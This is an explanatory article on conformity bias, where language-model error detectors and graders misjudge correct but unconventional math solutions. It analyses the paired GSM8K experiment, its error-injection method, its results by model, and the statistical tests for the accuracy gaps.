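# Conformity bias in error detection by language models: correct alternative solutions judged wrong

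## Error detection by language models and the meaning of conformity bias

Conformity bias is the tendency of language models to judge a valid solution less accurately when it departs from the usual method, so that they may call it wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Ask-Before-Detection* after testing ten models on school word problems and finding an average accuracy gap of about seven percentage points between usual and unusual solutions. They were concerned about classrooms, where a pupil whose correct but unusual solution is marked wrong has a reason not to try an unusual method again.

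The term "conformity bias" comes from social psychology. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, use it in a sense closer to the original, to describe a model abandoning its own answer because other agents disagree. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found that a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of the correct answers that 23 models gave on a broad multiple-choice test. A model that checks a pupil's solution faces no such group.

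### What an error detector receives and returns

An error detector is a language model that receives a question and a solution in numbered steps, and returns a verdict on each step. In Li and colleagues' version, the verdict is either "correct" or the name of an error. They illustrate the errors with a problem about a leaf on a sidewalk. Eleven gusts of wind each push the leaf forward 5 feet, and a swirl after each gust pulls it back 2 feet, so it ends up 55 − 22 = 33 feet along. Writing 5 × 11 = 50 is a calculation error, because the inputs are right but the result is wrong. Using 10 gusts instead of 11 is a reference error, which is a misuse of information from the question or an earlier step. If the solution omits the first step and starts with the swirls, the 55 in the later subtraction has no source, and the error is a missing step. Adding a final sentence in which another wind carries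 the leaf to 43 feet is a hallucination, because the question mentions no such wind. A fifth label, secondary error, covers a step that is wrong only because an earlier one was.

The scoring is strict: the model has to name both the faulty step and the kind of fault.

Other researchers ask the model only for the location of an error. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) takes its problems from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions that human annotators have checked. The model gives the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Scoring can still go wrong with this format. On a question about the tangent of 315°, the annotators put the first error at step 2. GPT-4 quoted the sentence about sine and cosine that the annotators had in mind, but put the error at step 3, so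 the exact-match rule scored its reply as wrong. ProcessBench numbers its steps from 0, and the model may have counted from 1.

A judge is a language model that scores someone else's work, or accepts or rejects it. An error detector is one kind of judge. Longer work usually calls for a grade. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that receives a competition problem and a candidate proof. It may also receive a marking scheme and a reference solution, which is a worked solution that helps it assess the candidate. The judge has to identify the errors in the proof and award it between 0 and 7 points.

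### Where judges are at work

Tutoring is the application closest to Li and colleagues' own. A tutoring program has to find a pupil's mistake before it can give a useful hint, which is why Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, treat finding the first wrong step as groundwork for feedback. The program also has to recognize when there is no mistake. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) instructs its human raters that a good reply does not invent errors in a correct solution. *MathEDU* (2025), a study of machine feedback on students' working, separates feedback that misjudges the final answer from feedback that misunderstands the student's approach. If conformity bias is what Li and colleagues take it to be, it belongs mostly in the second category.

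Universities have begun to test language models as graders of real student work. At UC Irvine, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, ran a system on 20 calculus quizzes with more than 1,000 students. Its scores were for reference only, and the teaching assistants' scores remained official. That caution seems sensible, given that *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) counts 167 flawed pieces of feedback on statistics exams, 30 of them on correct answers. The flaws included difficulty recognizing correct answers.

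Researchers who test AI systems on proofs also need graders, and human experts are slow and expensive. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces ProofAutoGrader, an automated grader that gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines, but the paper's main results still rely on human experts. The price of automated grading also depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid about 16 cents a proof for Claude Opus 4.7 and less than a fifth of a cent for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

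Judges also supply rewards in training, where a wrong verdict can affect what the next model learns. The process reward models in *ScalePRM* (2025) have almost the same form as an error detector. They take a question and a solution, label each step "correct" or "incorrect", and give a final yes or no.

### The merchant problem

Li and colleagues introduce the effect with a question about a merchant who can buy either $5,000 of jewelry or $8,000 of electronic gadgets. His adviser expects jewelry to rise by 2.5% within the month and gadgets by 1.2%. The task is to calculate the larger of the two profits.

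Solution A follows the approach most people would take. The jewelry earns 5000 × 2.5% = $125 and the gadgets earn 8000 × 1.2% = $96, so he buys the jewelry and makes $125.

Solution B asks instead how fast the gadgets would have to rise to match the jewelry. The break-even rate is

5000 × 2.5% / 8000 = 125 / 8000 = 1.5625%,

which Solution B gives as 1.56%. The gadgets will rise by only 1.2%, so they earn less than the jewelry, and the merchant again buys the jewelry and makes $125. The argument is sound, and for someone who has to compare many purchases against one benchmark it is arguably the handier of the two.

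GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open one, both accepted every step of Solution A. Both flagged the first two steps of Solution B and accepted the third. GPT-4o labeled both flagged steps calculation errors, while Qwen2.5-7B labeled one a reference error and the other a hallucination. The models flagged these steps even though Li and colleagues had told them in the prompt that a question may have more than one standard solution and to accept any reasonable one.

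A second explanation, however, is that Solution B is less precise than Solution A. The figure 1.56% is rounded. At that rate the gadgets would earn $124.80, so a very literal reader could say that the operands are right and the result is wrong, which fits the prompt's definition of a calculation error. Solution B also uses "the profit value for electronic gadgets" for a rate of profit, and the clause before that is hard to parse. Li and colleagues told the model to check the statements in each step as well as the arithmetic, so a model that objects to a muddled statement is arguably following their instructions.

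Rounding and unclear wording do not fully explain the verdicts on Solution B. Its second step only compares 1.56% with 1.2%, and the comparison is correct with or without rounding. If the step was marked wrong only because the previous step was, the proper label was secondary error, which neither model gave. Both models therefore misjudged Solution B, but one example cannot show whether the unfamiliar method or the unclear opening misled them. A version with 1.5625% and a plainer opening would have been a better example.

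### False rejection and false acceptance

A judge that only accepts or rejects can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Judge accepts the work | Judge rejects the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Work is faulty** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The verdict on Solution B was a false rejection, or two if one counts each step separately and accepts the rounding. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examines the opposite mistake on a mathematics learning platform, where some pupils reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and the software fails to detect the misconception. Two types of question, in which the faulty reasoning happens to yield the correct number, produced 71% of these failures. Of the two models compared, one had a detection accuracy of 84% and the other 57%.

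Such cases show that the table depends on what "correct" means. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors by the checkers that supply training rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that accepting a right answer with flawed steps is an error if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, but not if only the final answer counts. Error detectors are meant to check the steps, so the stricter standard applies to them.

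The table also doesn't cover cases where a detector rightly rejects a faulty solution but identifies the wrong step or misnames the fault. Li and colleagues count both mistakes as failures, so accuracy on their measure can fall without any increase in false rejections.

Research papers differ in what they count as "positive". Gupta and Joshi count acceptance, so their false positive is faulty work accepted and their false negative is correct work rejected. Grayzel likewise records a false positive when human graders gave a proof 4 points and the judge gave it 6, which is enough to pass. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also follows this usage, with a false negative being a correct program that the reviewing model rejects. But *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) uses "false-positive" for a machine-written test that fails both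 the student's program and the reference program, as 24% of the generated tests did. There, a positive result means that an error was flagged, just as a positive medical test means that the patient seems to have the disease. Because "false positive" can refer to either mistake, "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are clearer terms.

### Method, notation and style

A correct solution may look unusual because of its method, its notation or its style. Conformity bias concerns the method.

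Two solutions differ in method when they reach the same answer by different sequences of steps. *SMRC* (2025), which describes a system for repairing students' work, gives the examples of solving a pair of equations by substitution or by elimination, and a quadratic by the formula or by completing the square. The system's instructions forbid the model to switch methods while it repairs a solution, on the view that the student's choice of method is worth preserving. The conventional solution to a problem is the worked solution that comes with it in a dataset, or any other solution that uses the same method. An alternative solution is a correct one that uses a different method, as Solution B does.

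The fraction 2/4 and the decimal 0.5 are different notations for the same number, but a program that compares answers character by character will treat them as different. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that 14% of correct responses are rejected on average, and *TinyV* (2025) traces such rejections mainly to ordinary words in the answer or in the answer key. These checkers examine only the final answer, not the steps, so their failures are not evidence of how a judge treats an unusual method.

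Style covers layout, wording and the amount of detail. Yu and colleagues found that their grader took points off for disorganized or nonstandard presentation even when it had identified the solution as valid, so they added guidance to the rubric, the list of marking criteria, to discourage this. They handled unusual methods separately, by grading each submission against both a fixed checklist of expected steps and a "flexible" rubric that gave credit for uncommon but valid approaches. The student received the higher of the two scores.

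Real solutions tend to differ from a reference in several ways at once. Srivatsa and colleagues show a pupil's faulty six-step solution beside a three-step reference solution. The pupil introduces an unknown *x* where the reference calculates directly, and the intermediate quantities do not match until the pupil's fourth step. If a judge misjudges such a solution, the cause may be the algebra, the length or the presentation. Solution B has the same weakness as evidence, because a single step combines a new method, a rounded figure and a clumsy sentence. Isolating the effect of the method requires many pairs of solutions that differ in method and in as little else as possible.

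## The paired experiment on conventional and alternative solutions

Li and colleagues built 200 pairs, each with a conventional and an alternative solution to the same problem. They planted errors in copies of both solutions, asked ten language models to find the errors, and compared each model's accuracy on the conventional and alternative solutions.

### The problems

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. People wrote the problems, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. Li and colleagues drew their 200 at random from the roughly 1,000 problems in the GSM8K test set.

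Easy problems suit the experiment because the judge is unlikely to fail on the arithmetic alone. Srivatsa and colleagues cite a score of 96.8% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from 2024. They also found that a model's success in solving a problem had little to do with whether it could locate a student's error, so a judge can know the answer and still misread the working.

The word "conventional" is less justified. The GSM8K writers were told to explain their work as fully as possible but could use their own style, so a conventional solution is whatever one writer wrote. Li and colleagues did not check how many people would solve the problem that way. Because the problems are short, the writer's method is probably the common one most of the time.

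### Automatic Solution Permutation

When Li and colleagues asked a language model for a second solution, it often reworded the first, and a reworded solution can't be used to test how a judge reacts to a different method. They therefore made the model work from an algebraic expression. Their procedure is called Automatic Solution Permutation, and GPT-4o carries out each of its three stages under a separate prompt.

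The example is a student election with 100 voters. Candidate A gets 20% of the votes, candidate B gets 50% more votes than A, and candidate C gets the rest. The question is how many votes C gets. The conventional solution counts votes from the start. A has 100 × 20/100 = 20 votes. Half of 20 is 10, so B has 20 + 10 = 30. Together they have 50, which leaves 100 − 50 = 50 for C.

In the extraction stage, GPT-4o packs these steps into a single expression:

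100 − ((100 × 0.2) + ((100 × 0.2) + ((100 × 0.2) × 0.5)))

The brackets follow the steps of the solution. The first inner bracket is A's 20 votes and the second is B's 30, so the expression simplifies to 100 − (20 + 30).

In the permutation stage, GPT-4o rearranges the expression without changing its value. It may factor, multiply out or change the order of the terms. Here every term contains 100, which can move to the front, and 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 is the same as 0.2 × (1 + 0.5). The new expression is

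100 × (1 − (0.2 + (0.2 × (1 + 0.5))))

or, with the innermost product worked out, 100 × (1 − (0.2 + 0.3)).

In the explanation stage, GPT-4o receives the new expression and writes a solution that treats each bracket as a step. In this example, B has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as many votes as A, so B's share is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. A and B together have 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 of the vote. That leaves C with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is 100 × 0.5 = 50 votes.

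Both solutions have five steps and end at 50, but no calculation appears in both. The conventional solution converts percentages into votes immediately, while the alternative uses shares until the last line.

Li and colleagues automatically calculated each extracted expression and discarded any that did not give the right answer, then filtered the permuted expressions in a similar way. They ran the procedure three times for each problem to get three candidates. A graduate student in education reviewed all the candidates and chose the best one for each problem.

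Running the expressions guards against faulty algebra, but not against a faulty explanation, because GPT-4o writes the explanation afterwards. For instance, it could call 0.3 the combined share of A and B, and the expression would still equal 50. Only the graduate student could have kept such a mistake out of the final dataset, and Li and colleagues report neither the criteria for the student's choice nor a second opinion on it. If a flawed alternative got through, a model that correctly objected to it would be marked wrong. Each alternative is later used to make five test items, and flaws in 5% of the alternatives could lower a model's score by as much as five points. Choosing the best of three candidates should have kept the true rate well below 5%, but a reported estimate would have helped. Srivatsa and colleagues, who also had models rewrite solutions, checked 90 of the rewrites by hand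 and had a second annotator rate 30 of them. Most models in their study produced a correct rewrite more than 93% of the time.

The procedure also limits the kinds of alternative solution it can produce. Factoring and reordering change the sequence of calculations, but the new solution still evaluates an expression for the answer. Pupils also draw diagrams, set up equations with an unknown, or try numbers until one fits, and rearranging an expression produces none of these methods. The break-even argument in the merchant problem also seems impossible to derive this way, because it relies on a comparison that the expression for the final profit, 5000 × 2.5%, leaves out. If the election example is typical, most of the 200 alternatives differ only slightly from the conventional solutions.

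The two sets also differ in wording. Humans wrote the conventional solutions, and GPT-4o wrote the alternatives. In the election example, the conventional solution uses ordinary sentences about candidates and votes, while every step of the alternative is an instruction that begins with "Calculate". This difference in style could explain some of the accuracy gap. However, if familiar wording helped, GPT-4o should have performed best on text it had written itself, but its gap was one of the largest.

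### The planted errors

Li and colleagues created the faulty solutions by error injection, which means inserting one known error into a correct solution. They adapted the technique from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, by a different team (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That team sorted common mistakes into nine types and used GPT-4 to turn correct solutions into faulty ones, each with one error in one step. Three evaluators examined 180 of the 1,800 results and judged that 92.5% met the specification exactly.

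For the paired experiment, Li and colleagues used four error types that they considered common in real grading: calculation errors, reference errors, missing steps and hallucinations. They left out others, such as mistakes with units or formulas, and worded the definitions to make the four easy to tell apart. The reference error is not among the original nine types but seems to merge two of them, a value that does not match the question and a step that contradicts an earlier one.

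They set the type of error for each faulty copy and let chance decide which step to spoil. In the problem about the leaf on the sidewalk, where the correct working is 55 − 22 = 33 feet, the four errors have these effects:

| Type of error | Change to the solution | Later working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 5 × 11 = 50 | Still uses 55 | 33 feet |
| Reference error | 10 gusts, so 5 × 10 = 50 | Still uses 55 | 33 feet |
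| Missing step | First step deleted | Still uses 55, now without a source | 33 feet |
| Hallucination | Another wind adds 10 feet at the end | None | 43 feet |

The later steps do not carry the planted error forward. The faulty solution contains 5 × 11 = 50 but continues with 55 and arrives at the right answer, whereas a pupil who made this mistake would normally go on to 50 − 22 = 28. Only the hallucination changes the final answer, so a judge that checked only that answer would miss three of the four errors.

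Leaving the later steps unchanged also means that a careful judge could find a second error. If the first step ends in 50 but the third uses 55, the third step misquotes an earlier result, which fits the prompt's definition of a reference error. The official label covers only the planted error, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they scored replies that flagged both steps. Both sets have this problem, so it probably affects overall scores more than the gap between the sets.

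Each solution yields five test items: the correct version and four copies, each with a different type of error. Each set has 200 solutions and therefore 1,000 items, 200 correct and 800 faulty.

### The prompt and the scoring rule

Li and colleagues asked the models to accept any reasonable solution, and specifically to take account of equivalent arithmetic expressions and not reject a solution merely for using one. Automatic Solution Permutation replaces expressions with equivalent ones, so the models had a clear warning about the kind of change being tested. However, they had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Li and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting separately, and it raised the scores of all ten models.

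For a correct solution, a reply presumably earns credit only if it flags no step at all. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 items that earn credit:

accuracy = (correct solutions fully accepted + faulty solutions with step and type both right) / 1,000

Requiring a model to name the type of error as well as the step can lower its score considerably. Li, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, on their faulty versions of GSM8K solutions. When asked only whether an error was present, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time. It located the first wrong step 84% of the time but named the type of error correctly only 52% of the time. Missing steps were the hardest type to name, and the models tended to describe many other errors as calculation errors. GPT-4 had to choose from nine types, which was harder than the choice in the paired experiment, but its results still suggest that some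 of the low scores in the paired experiment came from models that found the error and misnamed it.

### Results by model family

Li and colleagues tested one small and one large model from each of five families: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 from Google, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. The conference version added two Qwen2.5 models tuned for mathematics. The table below gives accuracy in percent and the accuracy gap in percentage points. A positive gap means the model did better on conventional solutions.

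| Model | Conventional | Alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.2 | 18.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38.2 | 34.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.4 | 39.5 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 20.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 16.3 | 8.4 |
| **Large models** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 43.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9 | 52.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2 | 55.6 | 9.6 |
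| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.3 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3 | 38.8 | 7.5 |
| **Models tuned for mathematics** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.2 | 20.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 43.5 | 39.9 | 3.6 |

Nine of the ten general models did worse on the alternative solutions. The average gap was about 7 points, with about 8 for the large models and 5 for the small ones. GPT-4o's gap was 9.5 points, or 95 fewer correct replies in 1,000.

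On average, large and small models lost similar shares of their scores on the alternative solutions. The large models scored 53.7 on conventional solutions and lost 15% of that on the alternatives, while the small models scored 31.3 and lost 17%. The large models' bigger drop in points does not show that they are more biased, because they had more correct replies to lose. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B each lost about a third of their accuracy, a larger relative loss than any large model's.

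Scores depended more on the model than on whether the solution was conventional or alternative. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on alternative solutions than GPT-4o did on conventional ones, and the same was true of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. But the gap between conventional and alternative solutions was as clear in strong detectors as in weak ones, and it was widest in Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best detector.

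Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, scoring slightly higher on the alternatives. A detector that accepted every solution would score 20%, because a fifth of the items are correct, and Llama-3.1-8B is within a point of that on both sets. Because it detects so little, its scores provide little evidence about bias in either direction. The other models' scores also need careful interpretation, because each combines correct and faulty items and so does not show how many correct solutions the model rejected.

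The two mathematical models have gaps of about 3.5 points between conventional and alternative solutions, half the average or less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly matched its general counterpart on conventional solutions and beat it by more than four points on alternative ones. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, by contrast, scored only about a point higher than its general counterpart on alternative solutions and nearly three points lower on conventional ones, so its gap is narrower mostly because it did worse on conventional solutions.

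### Differences between the two versions

The December 2024 preprint and the July 2025 conference version contain the same accuracy figures for the ten general models but present the gaps differently. In the preprint, Li and colleagues subtracted the conventional score from the alternative one and kept the sign, so the +0.7 for Llama-3.1-8B stands out among nine negative numbers. In the conference version they printed absolute differences, so readers have to compare the two accuracy columns to see that this model scored higher on the alternative solutions.

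Both versions of the paper also give two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on conventional solutions, 59.9 in the main results and 59.0 in the table that compares remedies. Its gap is therefore either 7.2 or 6.3 points, and the mean gap for the ten models is about 7 either way. Llama-3.1-70B's reported gap of 7.2 is 0.1 points more than the difference between its two scores, presumably because of rounding.

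For the conference version, Li and colleagues applied Student's t-test, a standard check on whether a difference could be due to chance, and marked every gap except that of Llama-3.1-8B as statistically significant. They do not state the significance threshold, or whether the test compared individual items or repeated runs of the experiment. If the 1,000 items in each set are treated as independent, the standard error of a gap is about two percentage points. Eight of the nine gaps are at least about three standard errors wide, so chance is a poor explanation for them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap of 3.5 points is only about 1.6 standard errors wide, so it deserves less confidence than its mark of significance suggests. This check is rough because the items in both sets come from the same 200 problems. Comparing the two solutions to each problem directly would be better.

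### Newer models

All twelve models date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the paired design on the same data with models from 2025 or 2026. Srivatsa and colleagues described Li and colleagues' method as the closest to their own, but they used only faulty student solutions, so their study did not test whether models reject correct alternatives. Their models were also mostly from 2024.

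*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) comes closest to rerunning the experiment, but it uses linear equations instead of word problems. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the usual solution first subtracts 2x from both sides to get 2x + 7 = −5, then reaches 2x = −12 and x = −6. The unusual solution first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then reaches 4x = −24 and again x = −6.

Doubling is one of six kinds of detour. Some solutions add the same term to both sides, collect terms on the right, or multiply or divide by a constant. Others multiply by an expression that contains x, or square both sides. These last two operations can introduce false solutions. For example, multiplying an equation by x − 1 makes x = 1 satisfy it. After either operation, the written solution has to check each candidate in the original equation and discard the ones that fail. Mazdarani and Toxtli checked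 every step with an exact-arithmetic program, so their labels do not depend on a language model's explanation or one person's review.

The experiment tested GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and Phi-4-Reasoning from Microsoft, three open reasoning models released in 2025. For each solution, the model had to judge whether the final answer was right and whether the whole working was valid, and identify the first wrong step. The conventional and alternative sets each contained 360 valid solutions and 720 faulty ones. Half of the faulty solutions ended in a wrong answer, and the other half reached the right answer despite an error in the middle, much like most of the leaf examples.

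The table shows how often each model declared the working invalid. The last column covers the faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | Valid, usual | Valid, unusual | Faulty, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% | 68.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% | 91.4% |

The first two columns of figures show false rejection rates, which Mazdarani and Toxtli measured only on valid solutions. The increase of 74 to 78 points is far larger than any gap in the paired experiment, although the two measures are not directly comparable. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-14B rejected valid unusual solutions more often than faulty ones, so their verdicts on unusual solutions were useless for judging whether the working was sound.

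Replies in the wrong format counted as errors, but they can explain only a small part of this result. Qwen3-14B marked the final answer correct in 90% of the valid unusual solutions, so at most 10% of its replies to them can have been wholly unreadable. In most cases, it marked the answer correct but the working wrong.

Mazdarani and Toxtli do not report results for each kind of detour, but their totals suggest that the models did not reject only the strangest ones, such as squaring both sides of a linear equation, which hardly anyone would do. Suppose that the six kinds are equally common among the valid solutions, and that each model rejected every solution that squared both sides or multiplied by an expression in x. To reach its total, GPT-OSS 20B must still have rejected at least 63% of the other solutions, and the other two models must have rejected over 75%. Those solutions involve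 nothing more unusual than doubling both sides or moving a term.

There are better reasons for caution. The detours are odder than the alternatives in the paired experiment, because doubling both sides of an equation brings the solution no nearer, whereas working in shares is a sensible way to count votes. The unusual solution also goes from 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 to 4x = −24 in one step, while the usual solution moves the x terms and the constants in two, and a model may have rejected the unusual solution because of that larger step. The verdicts were also inconsistent. When Mazdarani and Toxtli took a majority vote over seven replies, the models found no wrong step in 80% to 99% of the valid unusual solutions, yet judged 81% to 88% of the same solutions invalid. A false-rejection rate based on the location of the error would have been far lower.

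Mazdarani and Toxtli do not claim that their detours represent what students write, or that the results extend beyond linear equations. The three models they tested are also fairly small. Models from 2024 still wrongly rejected unusual working, but it is unknown how often the strongest models of 2026 do this on word problems.

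## What the accuracy gap can and cannot measure

The accuracy gap pools correct and faulty solutions, so it leaves open how often the models called correct alternative solutions wrong.

### Two accuracies in one score

Let C be the share of correct solutions that a detector accepts in full, and F the share of faulty ones on which it gets both the step and the type of error right. With 200 correct and 800 faulty solutions in each set, the score that Li and colleagues report is

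accuracy = 0.2 × C + 0.8 × F

and the gap between the sets is

gap = 0.2 × (fall in C) + 0.8 × (fall in F).

The false rejection rate is 1 − C, so it rises by as much as C falls. This formula doesn't determine whether the 95 items behind GPT-4o's 9.5-point gap are correct solutions, faulty ones or a mixture.

| Source of GPT-4o's gap | Right verdicts on correct solutions | Right verdicts on faulty solutions | False rejection rate |
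|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 95 fewer | No change | Up 47.5 points |
| Equal percentage-point falls | 19 fewer | 76 fewer | Up 9.5 points |
| Faulty solutions only | No change | 95 fewer (11.9 points) | No change |
| Opposite movements | 20 more | 115 fewer | Down 10 points |

A detector that became more lenient whenever it could not follow a solution would produce the pattern in the last row. It would accept more of the correct alternatives, miss more of the planted errors, and still show a gap of 9.5 points.

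Two models scored so low on the alternative set that they must have rejected some correct solutions. GPT-4o mini scored 18.4%, or 184 right verdicts. Even if all 184 were on the set's 200 correct solutions, it must have rejected the other 16. Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.3%, so it must have rejected at least 37. Both models scored above 20% on the conventional set, where the same reasoning doesn't establish any false rejections, so these scores don't show that either model rejected correct alternative solutions more often than correct conventional ones.

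Li and colleagues have released their code and data. If the release includes the models' replies, anyone can separate C from F by counting. If it includes only the test items, the models would have to judge the 400 correct solutions again, which is a small job.

Separating C from F would still not isolate every mistake about valid work, because a faulty solution also contains valid steps. Suppose that every solution has five steps, that a detector finds and names half of the planted errors, and that any false alarm on a valid step costs it the item. Let it wrongly flag 3% of valid steps in conventional solutions and 7% in alternative ones, independently of each other. A correct solution passes only if all five steps do, so

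C = 0.97⁵ = 86% on the conventional set and 0.93⁵ = 70% on the alternative set.

A faulty solution has four valid steps, so

F = 0.5 × 0.97⁴ = 44% and 0.5 × 0.93⁴ = 37%.

The overall scores in this invented case are 52.6% and 43.8%, close to GPT-4o's 52.9% and 43.4%. False alarms on valid steps cause the whole gap, but more than half of it arises in faulty solutions. Other assumptions would fit GPT-4o's scores equally well. The example shows that a small bias in judging individual steps could produce a gap of the observed size, so a full analysis should also count how often each model flags a valid step.

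### A detector that accepts everything

A detector that always answers "all correct" has C = 100% and F = 0, which gives the 20% baseline on both sets and no gap. Llama-3.1-8B's scores, two and nine items above that baseline, could come from a model that accepts nearly everything or from one that accepts half of the correct solutions and diagnoses about one error in eight. When Li and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning first, its scores rose to 34.6% and 31.0%, and a gap of 3.6 points appeared. The lack of a gap under the basic prompt is therefore more likely a sign of weak detection than of fairness.

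Models sometimes give the same answer to every item. *SenseMath* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o mini could tell when a calculation allowed a shortcut. The model said yes every time, so it scored 100% on items with a shortcut and 0% on items without one.

An accuracy figure means little without the score a constant answer would get, and that baseline also depends on the mix of items. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small judges on solutions by two models, which solve 95.5% and 82.5% of GSM8K problems. A judge that approved everything would average 89% accuracy on those solutions, compared with 20% in the paired experiment.

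*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by reporting accuracy on correct solutions (C) and faulty solutions (F) separately. It then combines them in a harmonic mean, 2CF / (C + F), which is low when either accuracy is low and zero for a detector that accepts every solution. Its GSM8K portion is nearly balanced, with 193 correct solutions and 207 faulty ones.

### Whether the gaps exceed chance

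If the two sets were unrelated samples, the standard error of a gap would be

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/1,000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1,000],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it comes to about 4.2 points, which is wider than the gap of 3.5. The other eight gaps that Li and colleagues mark as significant clear the margin easily.

Pairing the items can narrow this margin, because problems that are hard in one form tend to be hard in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it applies equally to one model that judges two versions of each item:

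paired variance = variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance.

The margin shrinks as the two sets of verdicts become more correlated, meaning that the same problems tend to be hard in both. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap would be significant if this correlation exceeded about 0.31. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the effect of pairing with a set of 164 programming problems on which a model scores 50%. An unpaired comparison with another model needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance, while a paired one typically needs 8, or only 2 to 4 if several answers are averaged for each question.

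McNemar's test is the usual tool for paired verdicts that are either right or wrong. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the conventional verdict is right, and c the number in which only the alternative verdict is right. The statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Pairs with two right verdicts or two wrong ones drop out, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. *Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, gives a medical example with 156 patients who had back surgery. After the operation, 37 could newly walk more than 500 meters and 20 no longer could. The other 99 did not change category. The statistic is 17² / 57 = 5.07, which corresponds to a probability of 2.4% if surgery made no difference.

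For Claude 3.5 Haiku, b − c is 35. If b were 135 and c were 100, the statistic would be 5.2 and the gap would be significant. If b were 235 and c were 200, the statistic would be 2.8 and the gap could be due to chance. The gap is significant only if fewer than about 319 pairs have differing verdicts. If the two verdicts in each pair were unrelated, about 464 pairs would differ, so significance depends on how closely the paired solutions match. The correct solutions match well. The faulty ones match less well because the step to alter was chosen at random, so the error may be in different places in the two copies.

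McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but here they are not. Each problem supplies five pairs, one correct and four faulty. A model that misunderstands the question may fail on all five, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Miller gives a comparable case in MGSM, a test with 2,500 items made by translating 250 school problems into several languages. The standard error is 0.86 points when the items are treated as independent and 1.62 points when they are grouped by problem.

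Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, met the same difficulty when they compared patients' answers with those of relatives. Each patient and relative answered many questions, so they used a version of McNemar's test that Durkalski and colleagues had adjusted for groups. With five pairs per problem, the adjusted statistic simplifies to

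χ² = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀₀)² / (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₀₀²),

where d is b minus c for a single problem. A problem on which the conventional version wins all five pairs adds 25 to the denominator, whereas in the ordinary test it would add only 5. A problem with one win each way adds nothing.

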